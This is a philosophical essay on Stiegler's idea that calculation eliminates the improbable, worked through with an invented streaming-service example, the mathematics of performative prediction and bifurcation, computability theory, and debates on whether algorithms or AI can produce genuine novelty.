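Stiegler uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between understanding and reason to explain what people lose. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the understanding applies concepts to what the senses deliver, and reason looks for principles that unify the results. In Stiegler's version, the understanding analyses, which machines can do in its place, while reason draws things together, decides and sets ends. He told the seminar that Kant would have had no objection to automating the understanding. A streaming service can sort a million songs by tempo or by who else liked them, but it takes reason to decide whether Nora should spend the evening with something soothing or learn to follow something difficult, because that is a question about ends.

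This is a loose reading of Kant, as Stiegler partly admitted. For Kant, the understanding also draws things together, by combining scattered impressions into the experience of an object. But Stiegler's argument depends only on the more familiar distinction between finding the best means to a goal and choosing the goal. The service does have a goal, perhaps to keep people listening for as long as possible, but the company chose it, not Nora. Rouvroy and Berns make the same point about personalized marketing, which they say adapts people's desires to what is for sale.

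Speed matters because a calculation can finish before deliberation begins. Rouvroy says such systems affect people "at the level of reflex", by sending alerts and prompts. Nora's music service only has to act within the few seconds she would need to form a wish.

But a fast calculation preempts her choice only if the service acts on the result by default. If the service waited for her after every song, it could calculate just as fast and she would have all the time she wanted to choose. The argument from speed is therefore mainly about defaults and deadlines, which designers can change. Rouvroy and Berns also acknowledge that sparing people trivial choices may free them for more interesting tasks.

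### The reply to Anderson

In "The End of Theory", Anderson had argued that enough data would make theories of human behaviour unnecessary. Stiegler's main reply is that this abolishes the difference between fact and law. However often people steal, theft remains illegal, because a law is a promise about how people want to live. In science too, he argues, someone has to interpret the facts and commit to a principle that goes beyond them. In a lecture at Durham University, Stiegler (2015) added that knowledge is an open system, and that Anderson had failed to see that closing such a system destroys it.

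The comparison with judges is weak because a well-confirmed exception can refute a law of physics, while a theft doesn't invalidate the law against theft. Rouvroy and Berns give a better reply when they warn that correlations can help produce what they seem to reveal. Suppose the service finds that Nora plays a lot of jazz on Sundays. She may like jazz then, or the service may have been queueing it for her. More data of the same kind won't show which. Its engineers would have to fill the queue at random for a few weeks and compare what she plays, which means starting from a hypothesis about the effect of their own recommendations.

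Stiegler thought events had refuted Anderson within four months. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the banks' risk models had relied on only about twenty years of data. Stiegler concluded that finance had gained in understanding but lost its reason. The case supports his view that calculation on past data can lead people to overlook rare events. It doesn't support the claim that calculation eliminates such events, since the crash happened anyway, and the banks' confidence in their models had probably made it worse. Stiegler could reply that a crash produces no new knowledge and so isn't the kind of improbable event he wanted to protect.

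### A loop with numbers

Computer scientists have a theory of predictions that change what they predict. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model in use, so that a model with parameters θ produces data from D(θ). Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or penalty for error, that the model incurs on a piece of data z. Engineers collect data under the current model, fit the best new model to them, deploy it and start again:

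θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

If this process converges, the model is performatively stable, meaning that "it appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to" (*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, 2024).

A forecast can influence its own data and still end up correct, as an invented example shows. Nora listens only to jazz and pop, and left to herself she would choose jazz 30% of the time. She picks 40% of her songs and lets the queue supply the other 60%. The service forecasts her share of jazz, θ, and fills the queue in the same proportion. Her actual share is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6θ, or 0.12 + 0.6θ. Because a visitor has been using her account, the service starts with a forecast of 80%. In the first month 60% of what she hears is jazz, so the service lowers its forecast to 60%. Her share falls to 48% the next month and about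 41% the month after. The gap between the forecast and 30% shrinks by two fifths every month, so the forecast settles at 30%, Nora's own taste.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The last condition means ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is how much the slope of the loss can change with the data or the model. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, and for Nora it is 0.6.

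If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For a contrary listener whose share of jazz is always 1 − θ, a forecast of 80% produces 20%, a forecast of 20% produces 80%, and the cycle repeats forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on older data as well can help for a broad class of problems. If the service averages the contrary listener's last two months, it forecasts 50% and gets 50%. Deploying new models too eagerly can also shift the data so much that it hinders convergence, according to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). But stability is easier to reach than these failures suggest. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, however people respond, any method of continual learning reaches stability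 if its average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the least error when we account for its influence on what it predicts. Suppose each of Nora's songs counts as 1 for jazz and 0 for pop, and the error is the squared difference from the forecast. At the stable forecast of 30%, the average error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If the service forecasts no jazz and queues none, Nora still plays 12% jazz by her own choice, and the average error is only 0.12. The service can therefore reduce its error by making Nora more predictable, which is the closest the mathematics comes to what Stiegler feared. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for this solution, but a system that learned from the long-run effects of its recommendations might find it.

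The service can also lose the jazz by favouring whatever is already likely. Suppose it squares the two probabilities and rescales them, as a language model does at a temperature of 0.5. A forecast of 30% jazz then gives a queue with about 16%. Suppose also that Nora's taste may move a tenth of the way each month toward what she has just heard. In the table below, the first case starts from the mistaken forecast of 80% and the other two from the correct one of 30%.

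| Share of jazz in Nora's listening after | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue matches the forecast, taste is fixed | 60% | 41% | 32% | 30% | 30% |
| Queue exaggerates the forecast, taste is fixed | 21% | 14% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Queue exaggerates the forecast, taste follows listening | 21% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

In the second case the jazz can't fall below 12%, because Nora keeps choosing it. It keeps falling toward zero only in the third case. Elimination in this example therefore requires both a system that exaggerates what is probable and a person whose wishes adapt to what the system provides. Stiegler has a reason to expect wishes to adapt, since on his account of memory past listening shapes later listening. But he gives no figure for how strongly tastes adapt, which would have to be tested by experiment.

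The exaggerating queue can also make listeners with the same tastes diverge. Someone with a fixed and equal liking for jazz and pop keeps hearing a balanced mix if the queue supplies less than half of their songs. Above half, the balance becomes unstable, and at 60% they end up with 72% of whichever genre got ahead by chance and 28% of the other. Mathematicians call this kind of change a bifurcation, and here a calculation causes it.

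Text generation can eliminate the improbable more literally. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in a language, a random sample of a thousand words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that merely copied the frequencies in such a sample would give the word a probability of zero and never produce it. The word would then be missing from any training data that model generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) brings together earlier results, including several studies in which repeated training on generated text led to this kind of loss and others in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilized the process.

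### From steering to eliminating

Stiegler didn't think the improbable could disappear completely while the system carried on as before. He told Rouvroy that algorithmic governmentality "can only lead to failure", and cited Kaplan's view that Google's model would end by destroying the variety of language it exploits. In *Crediting Stiegler*, Moore objects that Stiegler attacked the pursuit of certainty in computing while being dogmatically certain of his own arguments. The prediction of failure is a good example, because nothing in the loop guarantees a collapse. In the second row of the table, Nora could become narrower and the service could still go on forever.

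Engineers can also build a recommender to explore. It might set aside part of the queue for songs whose appeal it can't yet estimate, because a song that nobody hears yields no data. In the third case above, filling a tenth of the queue with equal amounts of jazz and pop would stop the decline at about 5%. Stiegler could answer that the service explores in order to predict better, and that whatever Nora does with an unfamiliar song will go into her profile. That is true, but she has still heard the song, and she may take up the saxophone because of it, whatever the company's purpose was. His answer shows that exploration doesn't give her control over the queue, but it doesn't support the claim that calculation eliminates the improbable.

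Prediction can even reveal improbable things. Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was off course only because they had calculated where it should be, and Urbain Le Verrier used the discrepancy to work out where to look for an unknown planet, Neptune. He later found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and proposed another planet to account for it, but nobody ever found one. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

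Stiegler would stress that calculation revealed a discrepancy both times but couldn't determine whether to look for a planet or replace the theory. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he writes that interpretation always means deciding between possibilities that the records open up, and that no automated system of records can make the choice. Even if he is right, the astronomers would have had nothing to interpret without the calculation. His complaint applies better to a system that automatically adjusts to every discrepancy. If Nora suddenly starts playing opera, the service updates her profile without anyone asking why.

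Fashion and mass markets also made people more alike long before computers did. Stiegler agrees, and says in the 2018 lectures that radio, television and advertising had been standardizing people's memories and expectations for nearly a hundred years. He mentions the slogan "I like Ike" from the 1956 American presidential campaign. Since he counts markets as a form of calculation, this history is part of his argument, but he must also explain what digital systems add. He answers that a broadcaster sent everyone the same programme, whereas a network responds to its members one by one and almost immediately.

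Rouvroy and Berns add that people could define themselves against the average. A teenager who hated the songs in the charts knew what to rebel against and could find others who hated them too. Unlike radio, a streaming service gives that teenager a queue of rebellious music, and refusing one's own profile feels like refusing to be oneself. This complicates the charge of standardization, because if every listener gets a different queue, people may grow less alike while each of them becomes easier to predict.

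## What is the incalculable, and is it the same as the uncomputable?

Stiegler uses "improbable" and "incalculable" almost interchangeably, and his argument tends to merge five different things: the random, the chaotic, the uncomputable, the merely unforeseen, and what he calls the incalculable. For example, Nora's streaming service might fail to guess her next song because she tossed a coin, because her mood shifted by an amount too small to measure, or because the engineers never thought of using the weather. Only some of these failures point to a limit on calculation.

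### Five kinds of surprise

An event is random in the strict sense if nothing that came before it settles the outcome. Quantum mechanics gives an atom of caesium-137 an even chance of decaying in the next thirty years, and on the usual understanding of the theory, no further fact about the atom would let a physicist predict when it will decay. Most of what people call random is not random in this sense. *The Quantum Frontier* (2012) contrasts everyday randomness, which depends on what we know and can compute, with the "absolute randomness" of quantum events. Physicists can still calculate a lot about absolutely random events. For example, they can predict that about a tenth of a gram of caesium-137 will be left from one gram after a century.

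In a chaotic system, fixed laws determine every event, but a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows until the forecast is useless. Physicists since Henri Poincaré have therefore understood the randomness of classical physics as "deterministic unpredictability", the phrase used in *Randomness and Multi-level Interactions in Biology*. In the solar system, for example, the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres in ten million years, but to about 150 million kilometres in a hundred million years.

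A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves every case of it. The best-known example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to predict what that program would do when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If we give D its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist. People can still work out what many particular programs will do, but no single method works for all of them.

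Other things surprise us only because nobody had calculated them. The thirteenth of the month falls on a Friday more often than on any other day of the week, 688 times in every 400 years. The calendar reformers of 1582 determined this when they set the rule for leap years, presumably without noticing, and anyone can check it by counting.

One of Stiegler's examples of the incalculable is the object of desire, which, he says on page 13 of the *Nanjing Lectures*, "infinitizes itself, that is, it exceeds all calculation". He means that lovers treat each other as beyond any price or exchange, and he thinks that trust, and therefore economic credit, depends on attachments of this sort. This is a claim about what someone is worth to another person, so it could be true even if we could predict whom everyone will love.

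The uncomputable is a poor match for Stiegler's incalculable, although the terms sound closely related. Turing's theorem concerns tasks with infinitely many cases. Any finite text, whether a love letter or Einstein's papers on gravity, is computable in the technical sense, because a program can simply contain the text and print it. How a program might arrive at a text it doesn't already contain is a separate question. An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable, since there are far more endless series than there are programs to generate them. If the incalculable were the same as the uncomputable, an endless record from a Geiger counter next to some caesium would almost certainly qualify as incalculable, and Einstein's papers would not.

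### Heidegger and Derrida

Stiegler took the word mainly from philosophy. Martin Heidegger used "calculation" for a whole way of dealing with the world. In a 1955 speech in his home town, he contrasted calculative thinking, which reckons with given conditions to reach definite goals, with meditative thinking, which asks what things mean. He said that thinking can be calculative even without numbers or machines. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, his example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works, whether he knows it or not, for the paper industry. The forest has become *Bestand*, or standing reserve. *Gestell*, often translated as "enframing", is Heidegger's name for the arrangement that makes everything appear as such stock. He first presented these ideas to the Club of Bremen on 1 December 1949, according to Babich in *Constellating Technology*.

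In a 1938 lecture, "The Age of the World Picture", Heidegger said that when planning and measurement become gigantic, they themselves turn into something incalculable, which then hangs over everything like a shadow. So he didn't place the incalculable in a separate region that calculation can't enter. The financial system before the 2008 crash would be a fair modern example, because the banks' separate calculations together produced something that none of them had calculated.

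He called the possible way out of this condition *Ereignis*. The word is ordinary German for "event", but Heidegger also hears *eigen* ("own") in it, and uses it for a moment when human beings and being come into their own through each other. On page 10 of the lectures, Stiegler proposes to interpret *Gestell* as exosomatization in the Anthropocene and *Ereignis* as the Neganthropocene. Heidegger's own remark in 1957 that *Gestell* was a prelude to *Ereignis* gives this reading some support. But Heidegger didn't believe that anyone could bring *Ereignis* about by effort, whereas Stiegler, on the same page of the lectures, calls for a revolutionary movement in the economy. Lynes, in *After Biodeconstruction in the Neganthropocene*, is closer to Heidegger here, and argues that the transition needs a kind of "letting" that is fundamentally different from doing. Lynes also points out that Jacques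 Derrida thought of the event differently, as something that people can't foresee or make their own, and at first can't even understand.

In *Force of Law* (1992), Derrida applied the idea to courts. He wrote that "law is the element of calculation", whereas justice is incalculable. Suppose a judge fines a speeding driver the amount given in a table. The fine is lawful, but on Derrida's account it is just only if the judge also decides afresh that the rule suits this driver, who may have been taking an injured child to hospital. Parliament could add a rule for emergencies, but then a judge would have to decide whether a sprained ankle was an emergency. Derrida still sees a need for rules. He says it is just that there should be law, and that justice "requires us to calculate with the incalculable".

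Derrida's argument concerns what justifies a decision, regardless of whether anyone could have predicted it. A judge's verdicts can be predictable and still just, and deciding them by coin toss would make them unpredictable without making them just. So the argument gives no direct support to the strong claim that a calculation can never produce a new idea. It is more relevant to the social claim, because officials who follow a program in every case have stopped asking whether the rule suits the person.

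In an abstract for *The Bifurcation Operation*, a workshop at Leuphana Universität Lüneburg (2025), Donovan Stewart argues that there "is" no such thing as "the incalculable", if the phrase means something people could reach or use as a guide. In Derrida it refers only to an openness that conditions every possibility, and the practical work is to negotiate, calculate responsibly and build institutions that will always be inadequate. If Stewart is right, Stiegler and his colleagues were wrong to say in *Bifurcate* that the data economy leaves no room for the incalculable, although people can stop doing this practical work. Stewart nonetheless welcomes Stiegler's late turn to bifurcation.

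### A bifurcation one can calculate

Erich Hörl and Daniel Nemenyi, who organized the Leuphana workshop, observe that Stiegler constantly calls for bifurcations but never explains the term at length. They list three sources he mentions in passing: Ludwig von Bertalanffy's theory of open systems, René Thom's catastrophe theory, and Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Garden of Forking Paths". The word comes from nineteenth-century mathematics.

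To see a simple bifurcation, stand a thin plastic ruler on its end and press down on it. Under a light load the ruler stays straight, and if you nudge it sideways it springs back. Beyond a certain load it bows to the left or the right. Let x be the amount of bend, positive to the right and negative to the left, and let r be the load, measured so that the critical value is zero. A standard equation for this kind of behaviour is

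dx/dt = rx − x³

The left side is the rate at which the bend changes, so the ruler is at rest wherever the right side equals zero. That is always true at x = 0, and if r is positive it is also true at x = √r and x = −√r. The slope of the right side, r − 3x², determines which of these positions are stable. A small nudge dies away if the slope is negative and grows if it is positive. At x = 0 the slope is r, so the straight position is stable under a light load and unstable under a heavy one. At the two bent positions the slope is r − 3r = −2r, so they are stable whenever they exist. As r rises past zero, one stable position is replaced by two. If r is 4, for instance, the ruler ends up at 2 or −2.

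Mathematicians can also calculate how the ruler gets there. With r = 1 and a slight initial bend of 0.01 to the right, x reaches about 0.83 after five units of time, then approaches 1. In the model, a perfectly straight ruler stays balanced at x = 0, but in practice a breath of air is enough to push it to one side. Isabelle Stengers and Ilya Prigogine emphasized this role of chance in the 1980s. It could understandably attract a political thinker, because near a branching point a small group of people might tip a whole society. Even so, we know in advance that the ruler will go left or right, with equal odds if nothing favours either side.

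Thom went further and showed that for a broad class of systems with up to four control parameters, sudden jumps come in just seven basic forms. Mathematical bifurcations are thus highly calculable, like the one that occurred when Nora's queue supplied more than half of her songs. Since Stiegler calls his bifurcations improbable because they are not calculable, he must mean something else. In *The Neganthropocene*, he describes the works of reason as intermittent fruits of thinking, each of which opens a branch in the course of things that the laws of that course can't account for. It is as if the ruler did something the equation had no variable for, instead of bending left or right. Stiegler also writes of the "impossible" in *Automatic Society*. Turner's *From Resistance to Invention in the Politics of the Impossible* traces this theme to the French writer Maurice Blanchot and connects it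 with the incompleteness that technology gives to human life.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

The nearest scientific counterpart to Stiegler's bifurcation is a claim about evolution. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution keeps changing the space of possibilities itself. (Stuart Kauffman is an American theoretical biologist.)

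Physicists begin by deciding what can vary. For billiard balls, the variables are position and velocity, and for a gas they may be pressure, volume and temperature. All possible combinations of their values make up the system's phase space. The laws of motion, a starting state and the edges of the table then determine the path of each ball. Physicists can handle chance in the same way, by listing the possible outcomes and giving each a probability, such as one sixth for each face of a die. They can also deal with systems in which particles appear and disappear, since a new electron has the same properties as every other electron.

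Longo and colleagues argue that the variables that matter in biology are the traits and functions on which natural selection acts, and that nobody can list these in advance. Their example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that lets a fish hover without sinking or rising, which in their account began as a lung. Water got into the lungs of some early fish, and a sac that held both air and water could evolve into an organ of buoyancy. A description of the lung as an organ for breathing would not have mentioned this function. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only in them, which had not been a possible way of life before. The bladder makes the worm's evolution possible but doesn't cause it in the way that the edge of a table makes a ball bounce. Longo and colleagues call this relation enablement.

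Longo and colleagues argue that without a list of possible functions there is no phase space, and that without one nobody can write equations of motion for evolution or assign probabilities to its outcomes. People who bet on dice know which outcomes are possible, but in evolution we don't know even that. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law entails the course of evolution, and say the same of economies, cultures and history. This would give Stiegler an event whose possibility was missing from every earlier calculation, which the ruler can't give him.

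Longo and colleagues support the argument by counting possible proteins. A protein 200 amino acids long can have about 10²⁶⁰ different sequences, because there are 20 kinds of amino acid for each position. They say that the universe couldn't make them all in 10³⁹ times its lifetime, even if all its 10⁸⁰ particles worked at the fastest rate physics allows. (The true figure is nearer 10¹¹⁹ lifetimes.) Most complex things will therefore never exist, and which ones do depends on history. But this can't make evolution incalculable, because "all strings of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20" defines the space of these proteins completely, however large it is. Longo and colleagues recognize that a failure to visit every state doesn't by itself change the space of states, so their case has to rest on functions.

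A physicist might object that the early fish and the water in its lungs were made of molecules, and that molecules do have a phase space, so the arrangement we call a swim bladder was always somewhere in it. Longo and colleagues reply that such a description leaves out what makes the arrangement a swim bladder, which is the job it does for the fish. They also think that some mutations depend on quantum events, so even a complete physical description would give only probabilities. These replies are reasonable, but they show at most that no theory framed in terms of functions could specify the outcome in advance. It doesn't follow that a process governed by fixed rules at a lower level can't produce new functions at a higher one. If the molecules in fish obey the laws of physics, fish are an example of such a process producing new functions.

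It is also unclear whether anyone has proved that the functions can't be listed. Longo and colleagues ask whether we could name all the ways existing human traits might be useful in the next three million years, and report that everyone says no. That answer is surely right, but it could reflect our own limits. A program that printed every string of letters in order of length would eventually print a description of each function that anyone will ever describe, along with a lot of nonsense. Longo and colleagues could answer that future functions may need new words, whose meaning depends on circumstances that don't exist yet. But then the difficulty is in understanding the descriptions and picking out the ones that work, rather than in listing them. They also discuss the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates, so a biologist might reasonably expect some outcomes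 of evolution.

### The robot and the coconut

Kauffman later turned this argument against artificial intelligence in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), written with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger. The paper begins with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment offers a creature, whether good or bad. For example, a step offers a way to climb. The paper then considers the uses of an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on a corner. Nobody can complete this list or deduce one use from another, since being a good paperweight doesn't imply that an object can crack a coconut.

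A program, they continue, works by deduction on a fixed ontology, the objects, properties and relations that its makers built in. It can recombine these without limit but can't add to them. They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig". A person with a leaking roof, by contrast, can plug the hole with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. The deeper reason they give is that programs don't want anything. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others bad. Nothing matters to a program in this way, so it has no basis for noticing what is relevant. They infer that no system equivalent to Turing's model of a computer can have artificial general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities.

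Putting the program into a robot doesn't help, in their view. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and the only tool in the room is an engine block. By moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it cannot distinguish this step forward from an irrelevant move like rolling to the left, so it can succeed only by luck.

One weak point in the argument is its use of "deduction". A computer's output follows from its program and its input, so in that sense everything the machine does is deduction. But the program's conclusions about coconuts needn't follow from its premises about coconuts, because it can guess, test the guess and keep what works. Roli and colleagues treat the first kind of deduction as if it were the second. The robot also depends on luck no more than the fish did. No fish knew that water in its lungs was a step toward buoyancy, yet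 Kauffman counts the result as one of evolution's real novelties. If blind variation and selection can open new possibilities for fish, we need a further reason to say that they can't do so for robots.

Roli and colleagues believe the difference between organisms and programs provides such a reason, and they point to experiments with digital evolution. In Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, some programs have evolved into parasites on others. Yet such simulations have tended to stall at a certain level of complexity, and a "new" food source in Avida is one that the programmers made edible at the start. This is good evidence about small closed worlds, but a robot's world is not closed, because the robot's makers didn't have to program the hardness of the engine block. The robot's camera can send only a fixed number of pixels, but the human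 eye also sends its signals along a fixed number of nerve fibres, about a million, and we don't conclude from this that people can see only a fixed list of things.

They answer several objections. One is that deep learning finds patterns nobody put in, and they reply that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success. Another is that programs often surprise their makers, and they reply that a surprising result may still follow strictly from the rules, as a chess program's moves do. The second reply is correct, and it separates unforeseen results from whatever they think organisms can do. But it also makes their thesis hard to test, because if a machine did find a new use for an engine block, they could always say that the use had been implicit in its program and data.

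They also describe a riddle that one of them found in the coffee room of a mathematics department, in which each row of digits equals some number. In a common version, 8809 equals 6 and 7111 equals 0. The answer is the number of closed loops in the printed digits, two in each 8 and one in each 0 and 9. The solver has to stop reading the digits as numbers and look at their shapes, which is a good small model of a change in the space of possibilities. But a program that received the riddle as a picture would already have the loops in its data, so the limit lies in how the problem is encoded, and a different encoding removes it.

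In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one commenter attacks the claim that an AI system's actions don't arise from "the historicity of internal organization". The commenter reads this as an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have plenty of in the billions of numbers they learn in training. This only partly answers the claim, because Roli and colleagues mean a body that continually remakes itself, and a file of numbers doesn't do that. But they still have to show why a thing must maintain its own body to find a new use for an engine block.

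Jaeger developed the contrast alone in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). He calls the architecture of current AI "too flat" because it lacks the circular organization across several levels that living things have, and he thinks bigger models won't change this. He would rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry" and drop the term "AI agent". He still held this view in July 2026, when he said on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026) that the fundamental difference is the ability to judge which problems are relevant. This version is easier to defend than the one about coconuts, because even if a machine may solve any problem it is given, there is still the question of who decided that the problem was worth solving. Stiegler makes a similar point when he reserves the choice of ends for reason.

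A related debate shows how much an impossibility proof would have to establish. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that artificial general intelligence can't succeed because nobody can model the human brain and mind perfectly. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics and haven't ruled out other kinds of theory. The same objection applies to the arguments about organisms and engine blocks. Roli and colleagues partly accept it, since they limit their claim to Turing machines and mention robots built from living cells as a possible exception.

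### Contingency inside computation

In a text published by Biennale Warszawa, Stiegler asks for "a new foundation for theoretical computer science" that would make automated calculation serve neganthropology. Several philosophers think computer science already contains more openness than he allowed. Luciana Parisi, in *Contagious Architecture* (2013), finds this openness in Ω, a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined in the 1970s.

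Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each binary digit, and the computer starts as soon as the digits form a complete program. Ω is the probability that the computer will eventually stop:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that stop

If the only programs that stopped were 0 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. A real programming language has infinitely many programs that stop. Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could solve the halting problem for every program of up to n digits. They would run all programs side by side and add up the shares of those that stopped, until the total matched the known digits. Any program of up to n digits still running at that point would never stop, because its share would push the total too high. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, none can produce all the digits of Ω. The digits are definite, but they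 have no pattern that would allow a shorter program to produce them. Some can still be computed, and in 2002 Cristian Calude and colleagues worked out the first 64 for one particular computer.

Parisi takes Ω to show that patternless, incomputable information is central to computation. She concludes that algorithms, such as those architects use to generate the shapes of buildings, do more than carry out instructions. In *Contingent Computation* (2018), M. Beatrice Fazi argues that there is contingency in formal systems themselves, even without faulty hardware or unpredictable users, because Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel proved that such systems can never be complete.

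Both authors are right that computation isn't a closed domain that we can survey in full. For some programs, no general shortcut will tell us what they do, so we have to run them and wait. But Ω isn't part of every calculation. A programmer can prove, for example, that a program for sorting a list of names will stop. Even when a problem is undecidable, its answers are determined, because each program either stops or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out. Turing's result therefore shows only that no general method can tell us which programs stop, which isn't enough to support Parisi's conclusion. It does, however, undermine the assumption that anyone who knows the rules of a calculation already knows its results.

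Yuk Hui, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Stiegler, treats contingency differently in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019). A recursive process uses its own results to decide what to do next. Hui traces this idea from Kant's and Schelling's accounts of organisms to cybernetics and modern computing. Unlike clockwork, which breaks down when something unexpected happens, a recursive system can take in the unexpected event and improve. This describes Nora's service better than "eliminating the improbable" does, since the service can learn from her sudden interest in opera. If Hui is right, calculation and contingency aren't opposites, and Stiegler's worry becomes who benefits from surprises and what those surprises can still change.

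None of these results shows that a brain can do what a computer can't. Turing's theorem says that no single algorithm decides every case of the halting problem, and nobody has shown that a person can decide every case either. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians failed to answer for more than 280 years. People can follow the argument about D and see that H must get it wrong, but a program that checks proofs can verify the same argument. People can also face a problem like H's. If someone asks Nora, "Will you answer no to this question?", she can't give a correct yes-or-no answer, although once she has spoken, everyone listening can see which answer would have been correct.

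## Why should human thought escape calculation?

Turing's theorem doesn't show that people have any ability that computers lack, so Stiegler needs other grounds for the strong claim. He gives several across his late lectures, based on a description of what thinking is.

### What thinking takes

Suppose Nora gets tired of her queue and takes up the saxophone. For years she plays scales and copies other people's solos. On a few evenings she plays something that surprises her.

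Stiegler thinks that human thought is intermittent. He starts from Aristotle's three kinds of soul, or ways of being alive: plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and human beings can also think. But people aren't thinking most of the time, and on page 304 of the *Nanjing Lectures* Stiegler stresses the "inevitable regressions and latencies" of the noetic, or thinking, soul. The emblem of the philosophy school he launched in 2010 was a flying fish, which Nony, in *Care as Invention*, explains as an allegory of a mind that leaves the water only now and then. Heaney (2019), in *Rhythmic nootechnics*, examines Stiegler's proposal for intermittent incomes, which he based on this reading of Aristotle. Stiegler's claim about the limits of calculation concerns the exceptions, so he can agree that a machine could do much of what people do on an ordinary day.

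Stiegler argues that desire lets human thought escape calculation. Aristotle's first mover doesn't move, but it sets everything else in motion because everything else desires it. Stiegler treats every soul as a relation to an object of this sort. Nora, for example, wants to play really well, but no performance will ever be quite what she wants, and what she means by "well" changes as she improves. Stiegler says that such objects, which include justice, don't exist but "consist". Ross (2023), in *Too Soon / Too Late*, gives the example of the English language. There is no English apart from what people say and write, yet speakers look things up in Fowler's *Modern English Usage* as though there were. Stiegler also takes from Freud the idea of sublimation, in which people put off satisfying a drive and its aim changes. The streaming service's aim can never be fully achieved either, since people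 could always listen longer, but that aim won't change the way a person's does.

Stiegler also argues that thinking belongs to bodies that die. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had argued that only a computation running on something like human tissue would think much as humans do. In the Shanghai lecture, Stiegler replies that the tissue matters because of its relation to death. Nora, for example, has a limited number of evenings, so it matters how she spends them.

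He adds that this relation resides both in the body and in what he calls the noetic necromass. Ecologists use "necromass" for dead organic matter, such as the fallen leaves that feed a forest's soil. The noetic necromass is the works that the dead have left behind, and Stiegler's example is the library of Trinity College Dublin. For Nora it would include the recordings of dead saxophonists. Ross (2021), in *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*, points out that there are far more books than anyone can read, so the ones a person does read express who that person is. Someone who reads a book a week for sixty years reads 3,120. The Long Room at Trinity holds about 200,000, and two readers who each picked 3,120 of them at random would have only about 49 in common.

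Finally, thinking needs other people. Stiegler builds on Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher of technology who held that an individual is a process that is never finished, and that people and groups keep forming one another. Stiegler calls the process by which one person's contribution becomes part of a shared stock of meaning "transindividuation", and on page 297 he identifies noesis with it. If other players pick up Nora's phrase and it changes how they play, it has become knowledge. In Shanghai he said that the faculties are "social, and not just psychic", using "faculty" to mean both a power of the mind, such as imagination, and a part of a university, such as the faculty of law.

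Stiegler sometimes adds a moral condition to thought. The French verbs *penser*, to think, and *panser*, to dress a wound, sound the same, and on page 327 he says that to think is to care, which means keeping techniques from doing harm. If this were part of the definition of thought, a brilliant and disastrous invention would involve no thought. He probably didn't mean to go that far, since he says on the previous page that the dreams people realize can always turn into nightmares.

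### Intelligence that was always artificial

Stiegler's argument does not appeal to an immaterial soul or to a special property of neurons. In the text published by Biennale Warszawa, he places noetic life in an "archipelago" with animals, plants, bacteria and viruses. He also thinks that ideas do not begin inside the head, because they also come from what people have already made. He therefore sees a lapse into idealism (p. 330) in Marx's claim in *Capital* that even a bad architect differs from the best of bees by having the building in mind before making it. He thinks that Kant could write the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* only because he could reread the first exactly as he had written it (p. 335). Similarly, nobody could have imagined a saxophone solo before Adolphe Sax invented the instrument in the 1840s.

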